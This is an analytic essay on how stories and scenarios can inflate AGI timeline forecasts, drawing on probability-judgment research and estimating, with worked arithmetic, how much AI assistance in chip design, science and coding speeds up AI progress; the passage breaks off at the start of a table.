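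The second event can't be more probable than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. They made the same error, to a smaller degree, about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Students made it too, giving 2.2% for a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

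A causal link seems to be much of the reason people judge a combination more probable than one of its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a randomly chosen man, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the equivalent error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the cause and effect together.

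They also found that mentioning a cause raises the judged probability of an action most reliably when the cause explains the action well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. The benefit-chain story meets all three conditions. Few people asked whether AGI will arrive by 2030 would think of materials science on their own, but once someone mentions it, the connection to chips is obvious.

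The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, because no forecaster saw both questions and so nobody knowingly ranked the more detailed event above the simpler one. Perhaps the people who read about Poland learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked, and 0.47% was the better estimate. The extra detail made less difference in the oil question, which fits this reading because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment whether one group guessed too high because of the story or the other guessed too low because they hadn't imagined it. The same doubt applies to anyone whose timeline shortens after reading a scenario.

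Other experiments count against the charitable reading because participants learned nothing new. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Everyone already knew that either man could win, but students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it had no further effect, so being easy to imagine may be enough to make an event seem more likely.

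Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), suggests that this happens because people temporarily assume that something is true when they explain or imagine it, and see how well it accounts for what they know. While they do this, they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information in ways that favor it, so they become more confident in it and less confident in the alternatives. Later research has consistently found that explanations raise confidence, according to Tešić and Hahn, and simple explanations, such as "AI improves science, and science improves AI", are especially believable.

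Experts also give too much probability to detailed scenarios, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in exercises described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins summarizes one of them in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. When Tetlock asked political experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the question into many scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and the probabilities added up to 158%.

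The experts who usually forecast best did worst in the exercises. Tetlock calls them "foxes" because they draw on many small ideas and distrust grand theories, unlike "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209%, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level even after the probabilities were scaled down to total 100%. According to Econlib (2006), the exercises, which also covered Japan's economy, raised experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and foxes who specialized in the subject were the most susceptible.

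Two countries are a small sample, and Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. If they had approved it, the inflated probabilities of Canada breaking up would have seemed reasonable. But probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happens, and a forecaster who gives each of ten routes to AGI by 2028 a modest chance can easily make the same mistake.

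Scenarios for long timelines are harder to write than scenarios for short ones, though they could inflate a forecast just as much. Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging by scenarios favors an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. AGI by 2028 is like the success of a plan. A chip shortage, a war, a flaw in current training methods or many other problems could delay AGI until 2045, and none of them makes a good story by itself.

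### Would the story be just as good if AGI were far away?

The likelihood ratio, which measures how far an observation should move a forecast, also helps in judging stories. A story is evidence for short timelines only if it would be less true, or harder to tell, if timelines were long. The benefit chain mostly fails this test. If AGI were coming in 2060, AI would very probably still be helping mathematicians and chip designers in 2026, and people would still be pointing out that mathematics and chips help AI.

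Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 30% chance. The forecaster thinks there was a 95% chance that AI would be visibly useful in these fields by now if timelines are short, and an 85% chance if they are not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so seeing that AI is useful in these fields raises the forecast from 30% to 32%. Hearing the same facts arranged into a story should not raise it further.

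A more specific story, such as one claiming that AI had already doubled the speed of chip development, would be better evidence because it would be much less probable under long timelines. But then the measured speedup would justify the update, and the forecaster could make it without the story.

A story can also describe something the forecast already includes, which is the double counting Greenblatt warned about. This mistake is easy to miss when the forecast just extends a trend line. Researchers were already using AI to write code in 2024 and 2025, so any speed this added is part of the trend measured in those years. Someone who extends that trend and then moves the date earlier because "AI is now helping to build AI" has counted that help twice. The help would be a new reason for an earlier date only if it grew faster than the trend implies.

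### What a story can add

Even so, a forecaster can learn from a story. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. They object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

The best reason to revise a forecast after hearing a story is that the story describes a route the forecaster had never considered. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the forecaster started with a complete list of possibilities and uses new evidence only to change their probabilities, not to add to the list.

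Economists and philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) worked out how a rational person might respond to it. One of their examples is yellow fever in Panama. French doctors there stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried the fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever, but they had not considered that one could lead to the other.

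Under Karni and Vierø's rule, a person who discovers a new possibility takes probability from all the old ones in proportion. If the new possibility gets probability δ, then

new probability of each old possibility = (1 − δ) × its old probability

The ratios between the old possibilities therefore stay the same. Suppose a forecaster has considered only better software, and gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving later or never. They then realize that AI-designed chips could also bring AGI by 2030, and give this new route 10%. The old probabilities shrink to 18% and 72%, and the total chance of AGI by 2030 rises to 28%.

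The rule doesn't supply the 10%. Karni and Vierø say so themselves, and *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) treats this as a main feature of the theory. With 1% instead, the forecast would rise only to 20.8%. So a new route can justify a revision without new data, but the forecaster needs another reason to make a large one.

Philosophers also dispute whether the old ratios should always stay the same. The rule extends a cautious principle that Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, summarize as holding fixed any belief that the new experience doesn't directly affect. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, notes that Anna Mahtani has found counterexamples to the rule. Roussos responds by separating two steps, in which a person first works out how the new possibility fits with the old ones and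 only then assigns it a probability.

The first step matters a lot for timelines. "By 2030" and "later or never" cover everything that can happen, so the chip route is already on the forecaster's list, as a more detailed version of "by 2030". De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends a view of this kind, on which discovering a possibility refines something the person already had, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning works well.

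If that is right, a careful forecaster's 20% should already have included some probability for routes nobody had thought of yet. Suppose these routes accounted for 5 of the 20 points. If someone then discovered a route worth 4 points, those points would come out of the 5, and the forecast could stay at 20%. Forecasters also discover new obstacles, as Kokotajlo did in February 2025. Someone who looks only for new routes will predictably keep shortening their timeline.

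Stories can also draw attention to a false assumption or a missing part in a forecaster's method. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes AI speeding up software research but leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy. Lifland thought this made the model's progress after full coding automation too slow. The AI Futures Project reports that in January 2026 Lifland therefore set a median for TED-AI (AI better than top experts at virtually everything) a year and a half earlier than the model's output.

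This is close to the benefit-chain story, and here it gave a legitimate reason for an update. Lifland could identify what the model left out and estimate how much it mattered, although the year and a half was a judgment, not a calculation. The change affected only the later milestone; for the Automated Coder milestone, Lifland's median was a year and a half *later* than the model's output. The same effect also justifies only one update. Someone who starts from Lifland's January forecast and then reads an article about AI-designed chips has no reason to move the date again unless the article shows that the effect is bigger than Lifland assumed.

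### Burdensome details and the multiple-stage fallacy

A forecaster who has found a new route still has to decide how probable it is. Yudkowsky has published two warnings about this that seem to conflict.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky argues that every added detail should make a story seem less likely, but people tend to average the plausibility of its parts. In one experiment, 68% of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. The cut sounded like something Reagan would do, which made the combination more believable. In the benefit chain, AI's real success in mathematics can likewise lend plausibility to the much shakier claim that a new material will reach chip factories within two years. Yudkowsky recommends taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it.

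The obvious way to apply this is to multiply the probabilities of the links. If a chain has five links and each has a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵).

However, multiplying the probabilities of each stage can give a badly wrong estimate. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cites Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

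Yudkowsky describes three mistakes behind such failures. First, people forget that each stage's probability must assume that all the earlier stages have happened. Even those who remember don't adjust enough, because if Trump has won four stages, their whole view of him was wrong. Second, they ignore other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities like 95%, so adding stages can make anything look impossible.

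Silver's original 2% may still have been reasonable. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more careful statement of the idea, places the likely error in the 50% figures for the last two stages, given that Trump had passed the first four. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that no other route to revival was likely enough to matter. Kaufman also points out that businesses routinely predict how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the total. Two disputed examples don't show that the method usually fails, but they do show two things to check: whether each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, and whether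 the estimate leaves out other likely routes to the outcome.

How much the mistakes matter depends on whether the links succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI's research skills carry over well to new fields. If they do, each of the five links has a 95% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Each link still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 40%.

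| | Links independent | Links succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of five links | 17% | 40% |
| At least one of three such chains | 42% | 52% |

The second row covers a forecaster who can think of three separate routes. Having more routes raises the probability in both columns, but by less when all of them depend on the same thing. Treating three of the 40% chains as independent would give 78%, which is far too high. Ignoring correlation therefore makes a single chain look too unlikely and a list of alternatives look too likely, so skeptics and enthusiasts can both misuse the arithmetic.

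Yudkowsky's two warnings are compatible because they apply to different claims. Each added link lowers the probability that AGI arrives through a particular chain, but describing that chain in detail doesn't lower the probability that AGI arrives by 2030. A tiny probability for one chain is therefore a good reason not to rely on that chain, but a poor reason to expect long timelines.

### Two scenarios by Kokotajlo

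In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. By April 2025 it had held up very well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right", with a few exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, was by then helping with *AI 2027* and had a reason to be generous, but the misses seem small next to what the story got right.

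The scenario was almost certain to get at least one detail wrong, and it did. If a story has 20 details and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%. But the writer should still expect 16 correct details, which would be an excellent result for a forecast several years ahead. A reader commenting on *Burdensome Details* made a similar point, that people usually offer detailed scenarios to mean that something *like* this will happen. *Frankenstein* had no chance of coming true as written, but it still conveyed the danger of reckless experiments.

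The scenario's success should have moved people's timelines by different amounts, depending on how much of the progress they had already expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2029 when the scenario appeared and still 2029 in early 2022. It dropped to 2027 late that year, but Kokotajlo later wrote that things since early 2022 had gone mostly as expected. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 by July 2022, after AI did far better than Lifland had predicted on two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge.

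The success is also some evidence that Kokotajlo understands AI better than most people, so Kokotajlo's next scenario deserves more attention. The evidence would be stronger if someone had collected the other AI scenarios from 2021. People remember the scenarios that came true, and a success that stands out among many attempts is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if Kokotajlo had been the only one to try.

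*AI 2027*, the sequel by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, has AI overtaking people at everything during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The team didn't think this was the most balanced guess. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten suggests reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". It says the team kept 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

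A forecast's most likely year for AGI can easily differ from its median. A forecast might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 18% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year would be only 35%, and the median would be the end of 2028. Readers who adopted 2027 as their median because of the story would have had shorter timelines than the people who wrote it.

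Some newspapers made this mistake in reverse. The AI Futures Project complained that articles, including one in the *Washington Post*, compared the most likely year from the old forecast with medians from newer ones. By that comparison, Kokotajlo's forecast moved about three and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, but comparing medians gives a shift of about two and a half years.

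*AI 2027* is much more useful than the bare benefit-chain story because it estimates how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario's early 2026, AI assistance makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of research achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Overall progress would therefore be about 25% faster, a number others can dispute or try to measure.

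They also marked where the story gets weaker. Until the end of 2026 it mostly extends existing trends, but after that it depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. In the story, AI takes a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

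Alexander hoped the scenario would either make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible" or get critics to say exactly where they disagreed. Getting critics to be specific is a good use of a scenario. But the imagination experiments suggest that any vivid scenario, even a false one, would feel plausible, so readers who came away with that feeling had learned little about when AGI will arrive.

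### Sorting a story

A forecaster who has just heard a persuasive story can sort its parts by asking a few questions.

- If this detail turned out to be false, would the expected date change? If not, the detail is decoration, however interesting it is.
- Does the old forecast already include this path, through a model, a trend or an allowance for unknown routes? If so, it is an old path and the date should stay where it is.
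- Would the path look just as promising today if AGI were thirty years away? If so, its existence isn't evidence for short timelines, though it may still be missing from the forecast.

The answers depend on the forecaster as well as the story, as these examples from the benefit chain show.

| Part of the story | What the forecaster has already done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps mathematicians, who improve training methods | Extended a trend from years when AI was already helping at a similar rate | Old path |
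| AI automates chip research | Used a model that covers only software | New path |
| AI automates chip research | Moved the date earlier to allow for it | Old path |
| AI discovers a room-temperature superconductor in 2027 | Allowed for AI improving hardware in some way | Decoration |

For a new path, the forecaster should also estimate how probable it is and how much sooner AGI would arrive if it worked. If AI-designed chips have a 20% chance of bringing AGI two years closer, the expected date moves about five months earlier. The forecaster should also write down what chip companies would have to report over the next year or two if the path were real, and reverse most of the five-month change if they don't report it.

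## Putting numbers on each link of the feedback story

The benefit-chain story becomes testable once someone puts numbers on it. Each link should specify what AI improves, by how much, how long it takes for AI developers to benefit, and how much of AI progress depends on the thing improved. For example, the claim "Because of AI design tools, chips entering data centers in 2028 will do 10% more training per dollar than they otherwise would" covers all four points and could easily turn out to be false.

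Chips and algorithms were improving every year before AI helped, so the size of a link is the difference AI makes to that improvement.

The delays divide the story into two loops. In the short loop, AI writes code and runs experiments that improve the software of the next AI, and a company can use the results within weeks or months. The long loop depends on something outside AI software, such as a chip, a material or a power plant, which usually takes years to arrive. Many rounds of the short loop can fit before 2029, but probably only one of the long loop.

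### The long loop: chips and data centers

We can roughly estimate the share of AI progress that depends on better hardware. According to Wiblin, the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, while the world's supply of AI computing power triples every year. At that rate, a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing each year, and the rest of the tripling comes from higher spending. Because these two factors multiply, we compare them on a logarithmic scale, where cheaper hardware accounts for about a third of the growth in computing power (ln 1.43 / ln 3 ≈ 0.33).

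If computing power drives half of AI progress, as the AI Futures Project assumed in *AI 2027*, better hardware drives about a sixth of AI progress. AI that made hardware improve 50% faster would therefore make AI progress about 8% faster, and only after the new chips had filled the data centers. If hardware improved ten times as fast, AI progress would be 2.5 times as fast. The one-sixth figure is crude because prices also reflect demand. Wiblin notes that renting the same 2022 chip cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December.

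The best-documented gains come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made an important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

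The drop from 23% to 1% is typical of following an improvement one link further. Both final figures are real savings, worth a lot of money at Google's scale. But when computing power triples every year, it grows by 1% in a little over three days, so the two gains together equal less than a week of ordinary growth.

AlphaEvolve can find more than two improvements. If computing power and software efficiency each triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. Making that growth 10% faster would take an extra 25% a year, or about 22 more gains of 1% each. A system that runs day and night could plausibly find that many, and a forecaster could check by counting how many such gains companies report.

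AlphaEvolve also shows why it matters what would have happened otherwise. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit for Google's next AI chip, and engineers accepted the change. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper, the standard design software used later in the process independently caught the same inefficiency, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

Google has used AI for longer in another part of chip design, arranging a chip's large blocks. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a system, later named AlphaChip, that does this in under six hours, while engineers take weeks or months. Google said in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts for its latest AI chip had wires about 6% shorter than its engineers' layouts. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues disputed the research in 2023, reporting that older methods did as well or better. Google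 replied that they had skipped the system's pre-training and given it too little computing power.

Even on Google's figures, the effect on AI progress is small. Wires that are 6% shorter save some power and time, but they don't make the chip 6% faster. The weeks or months saved are a small part of the two years or more that a chip usually takes to go from first design to large-scale use. Factories still have to make the chips, and production of a better design has to wait for time on the machines that print the most advanced ones. Wiblin says the number of these machines is growing by only about 20% a year.

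AI systems became much better at this kind of work in 2026. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) gave models descriptions of operations research problems, such as controlling inventory or managing queues, and asked for algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best existing method on almost every case tested, even when it had to commit to an algorithm before seeing the cases. Performance improved sharply between models released less than eight months apart. Running a data center involves many similar problems, so companies can probably find gains like AlphaEvolve's more cheaply than they could in 2025. That doesn't mean large gains remain, though. Google had 0.7% of its computing to recover, and later models can improve only slightly on a rule that is already near-optimal.

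### A tempting chain: linear programming

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a new linear programming algorithm that its AI had discovered. An appealing inference is that AI models will soon train faster, because AI has found a better way to solve optimization problems and training a model is an optimization problem.

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest shipping cost, when both the quantity and its limits can be written as weighted sums. Mathematicians have known for decades that computers can solve these problems in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the method that first proved this, however, the number of arithmetic steps could also grow with the number of digits in the data. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that nobody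 knew whether this could be avoided. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", so the number of steps depends only on how many variables and limits there are.

The improvement, then, is to a guarantee about the worst case, which people who solve linear programs for a living rarely meet. They mostly use the simplex method, which is nearly 80 years old. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "nobody's seen it not be fast". Commercial software also usually stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so it gains little from a guarantee that covers numbers of any length.

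A polynomial algorithm may not be fast. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, points out that a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless. Recht's main example is an algorithm OpenAI released in October for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The algorithm beats exhaustive search in theory, but it runs exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than about 10 to the power of 10²⁵ variables, a threshold far larger than the number of atoms in the universe (about 10⁸⁰).

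This chain is weakest on the last question, how much of AI progress depends on the link. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of parameters in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the model's errors. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the training isn't a linear program. Linear programming can help with side tasks, such as scheduling jobs or laying out circuits. If it took up 1% of a company's computing and the new algorithm cut that to zero, the company would be about three days ahead.

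Better optimization doesn't guarantee better AI either. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave OpenAI's model open problems from public collections. For ten of them, nine years of work on commercial solvers had failed to find the best answer or prove that it was the best. GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed all the human-designed software, partly by using ordinary linear programming solvers for parts of the work. Rybin then asked it to optimize a small image-recognition network mathematically, without the usual training methods. The resulting network fit the training images perfectly but recognized only 70% of new ones, compared with 85% for a normally trained network. Developers want a model that does well on new data, and reducing the training error further can stop helping with that.

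OpenAI's companion result has even less practical effect. It disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many steps the textbook simplex method might need. This is major mathematics. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration that tried to settle the question in 2010. But Huiberts considers the result's practical relevance limited. The smallest counterexample apparently has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real solvers use tricks missing from the textbook method, such as shifting the limits slightly before solving. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with this shift, so the disproof explains why an existing trick works.

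Matrix multiplication makes a better chain, since AI chips spend most of their time on it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes another OpenAI preprint from the same day, which puts the exponent at 9/4. Doubling the width of two very large matrices would then multiply the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method. This too is the work required in principle. AI chips have circuits built for the ordinary method, and the theoretically faster methods tend to save time only on matrices far larger than any in use. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain came from a much more modest idea, a better way of cutting a multiplication into pieces that suit the chip.

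Theoretical advances sometimes become useful in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a linear programming algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee, and methods derived from it became standard in commercial software. The 2026 algorithm may also lead to faster software, but it would only speed up linear programming, and AI developers spend most of their computing on other work.

### Has AI sped up science as a whole?

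The long loop doesn't depend on any one discovery. If AI made all of science much faster, some of the benefits would probably reach AI, even if nobody could say which.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI-assisted work covered a range of topics that was about 5% narrower. AI may not have caused all of the difference, because ambitious and well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt it.

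*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared researchers before and after they seemed to start writing with a language model. They produced about a third to 60% more papers afterward, depending on the field. Much of this increase may come from faster writing. The study also found that polished prose was no longer a sign of good research, so the number of papers is now a weaker measure of scientific progress.

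Any speed-up also has to be set against a long decline in what each researcher achieves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a fall in research productivity of about 7% a year. If AI made every chip researcher 30% more productive, the gain would offset just under four years of that decline.

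Forecasters would like a measurement from inside a working laboratory, but MIT has disavowed a paper that seemed to provide one. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released by an MIT doctoral student in November 2024, described how a large company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the number of new product prototypes rose by 17%. Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported it. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

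The paper was so welcome because it supplied the number that the story lacked, which is a reason to check that number more carefully. Even a reader who trusted the paper could have noticed that the benefit shrank from 44% in the laboratory to 17% at the prototype stage, with factory production still to come. Anyone who had moved a timeline because of the paper should have moved it back in May 2025.

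The measured gains in the long loop are mostly a few percent, and the larger figures come from counting papers. These gains don't support moving a near-term AGI date by more than a few months. They are less informative about dates after 2035, when even slow links would have had time to take effect.

### The short loop: from faster coding to faster progress

AI companies report far larger gains in the short loop, where programmers may produce several times as much code. Estimating how such a gain affects the pace of AI progress takes three calculations.

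The first is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to show why speeding up one part of a computation has a limited effect on the whole. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a researcher spends half the working week coding and an AI makes coding 8 times faster, the coding takes a sixteenth of a week and the other work still takes half a week. The same work now takes 0.5625 of a week, so the researcher is 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would only be twice as fast. Wiblin makes the same point about AI companies, where coding takes up less and less of the staff's time as AI does more of it.

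This result is the labor uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an uplift of 4 as the point where a company would be indifferent between having AI's help and having staff who do *everything* four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. Writing four times as much code is much easier than reaching an uplift of 4.

The uplift can also be higher than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law applies to a fixed mix of work. When code takes little effort to write, researchers may write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool for inspecting one odd result. If extra code could replace other work fairly easily, an eightfold gain in half the work might give an uplift as high as √8, or about 2.8. But much of the extra code may be of little use.

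The second piece allows for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power, known as experiment compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses,

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is a production function, an equation that relates output to the amount of each input. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labor alone makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, because the researchers share the same computers. The uplift of 1.78 therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 1.78^0.55, or 1.37.

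Doubling experiment compute would also make software progress 1.37 times as fast. So in this model, making coding eight times faster helps about as much as this doubling. A company whose compute triples every year would double its compute in under eight months anyway.

Finally, software is only one source of AI progress. If it contributes half, and growth in training compute, which AI coding doesn't speed up, contributes the other half, then overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.37, or about 1.19. An AI that makes coding 700% faster would therefore make AI progress about 19% faster.

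The table applies the same steps to other starting points. The middle rows come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which compares the uplift Anthropic's staff reported from the Claude Mythos model with Greenblatt's much lower estimate.

| Starting point | Labor uplift | Software progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is half the work and 8 times faster | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
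| Coding is half the work and instant | 2 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos | 1.6 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Anthropic staff's reports for Mythos | 4 | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| What it takes to double the overall pace | 7.4 | 3 | 2 |

The last row works backward from a doubling of overall progress. If training compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast, which takes a labor uplift of about 7.4. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labor and compute as equally important, which raises the required uplift to 9, the square of the software speed-up. By Amdahl's law, even an uplift of 7.4 is impossible if more than about 14% of researchers' work still goes at its old speed, so AI that only codes could not achieve it.

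Outsiders can't see most of these inputs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power, and it includes Anthropic's own figures. If several companies published these figures regularly, outsiders could run the calculation above without guessing.

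### When the loop feeds itself

The arithmetic so far covers only one round of improvement. Better software makes AI systems better at research, and they then improve the software again. Whether each round is faster than the last depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the standard equation from economics:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

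Here A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the effort put into improving them, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As the algorithms improve, A^β grows, so researchers need ever more effort to keep the same growth rate. The paper counts only compute as effort, but Greenblatt's mix of labor and compute can replace E^λ.

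A single improvement in AI assistance therefore gives only a temporary boost. Software progress jumps to 1.37 times its old pace, but this uses up the easy ideas sooner, so progress gradually slows to its old rate. If β is 1 and software efficiency would otherwise triple each year, the boost eventually leaves software about three and a half months ahead. With a β of 0.5, the lead would be about seven months. As Cotra points out, the uplift has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace.

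It could keep growing if AI did all of the research, because software twice as efficient could then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In Greenblatt's model, twice the labor makes progress 1.46 times as fast, so the outcome depends on whether each doubling of efficiency makes the next one more or less than 46% harder. In the equation, the dividing line is β = 0.55. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year and the company's experiment compute never grows.

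| How much harder each doubling makes the next | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 months | 4 years |
| 46% | 12 months | 5 years |
| 60% | 17 months | 6 years |

In the first row, the feedback loop sustains itself and each doubling takes less time than the last, while in the third the loop weakens. The first doubling takes a year in both rows, so an observer at that point couldn't tell which was happening.

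Past growth gives a rough idea of β. Suppose that before AI helped much, software efficiency tripled every year while companies tripled their experiment compute and hired 50% more researchers. If we combine compute and researchers as Greenblatt does, effort about doubled each year to keep progress steady, which implies a β of about 0.65. Each doubling of efficiency would make the next 57% harder, and the loop would fade slowly. But if efficiency grew fivefold a year on the same inputs, β would be about 0.45 and the loop would feed itself. Estimates of past software progress are too imprecise to rule out either.

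The assumption about labor could also be wrong in either direction. Better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, which would strengthen the feedback. But doubling the number of researchers usually helps less than doubling the speed of the existing ones, because more researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work.

### Can labor replace compute?

Greenblatt's formula puts no ceiling on how much labor can speed up progress, so under it, enough AI researchers could make progress a thousand times faster on the same computers. Skeptics reject this because they think researchers would run out of computing power for experiments long before that.

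Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually puts a limit on output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's case for expecting such a limit. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, but cited an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The next table compares an elasticity of 0.7 with Greenblatt's formula, using the same weights and fixed experiment compute.

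| Labor uplift | Software progress, elasticity 1 | Software progress, elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
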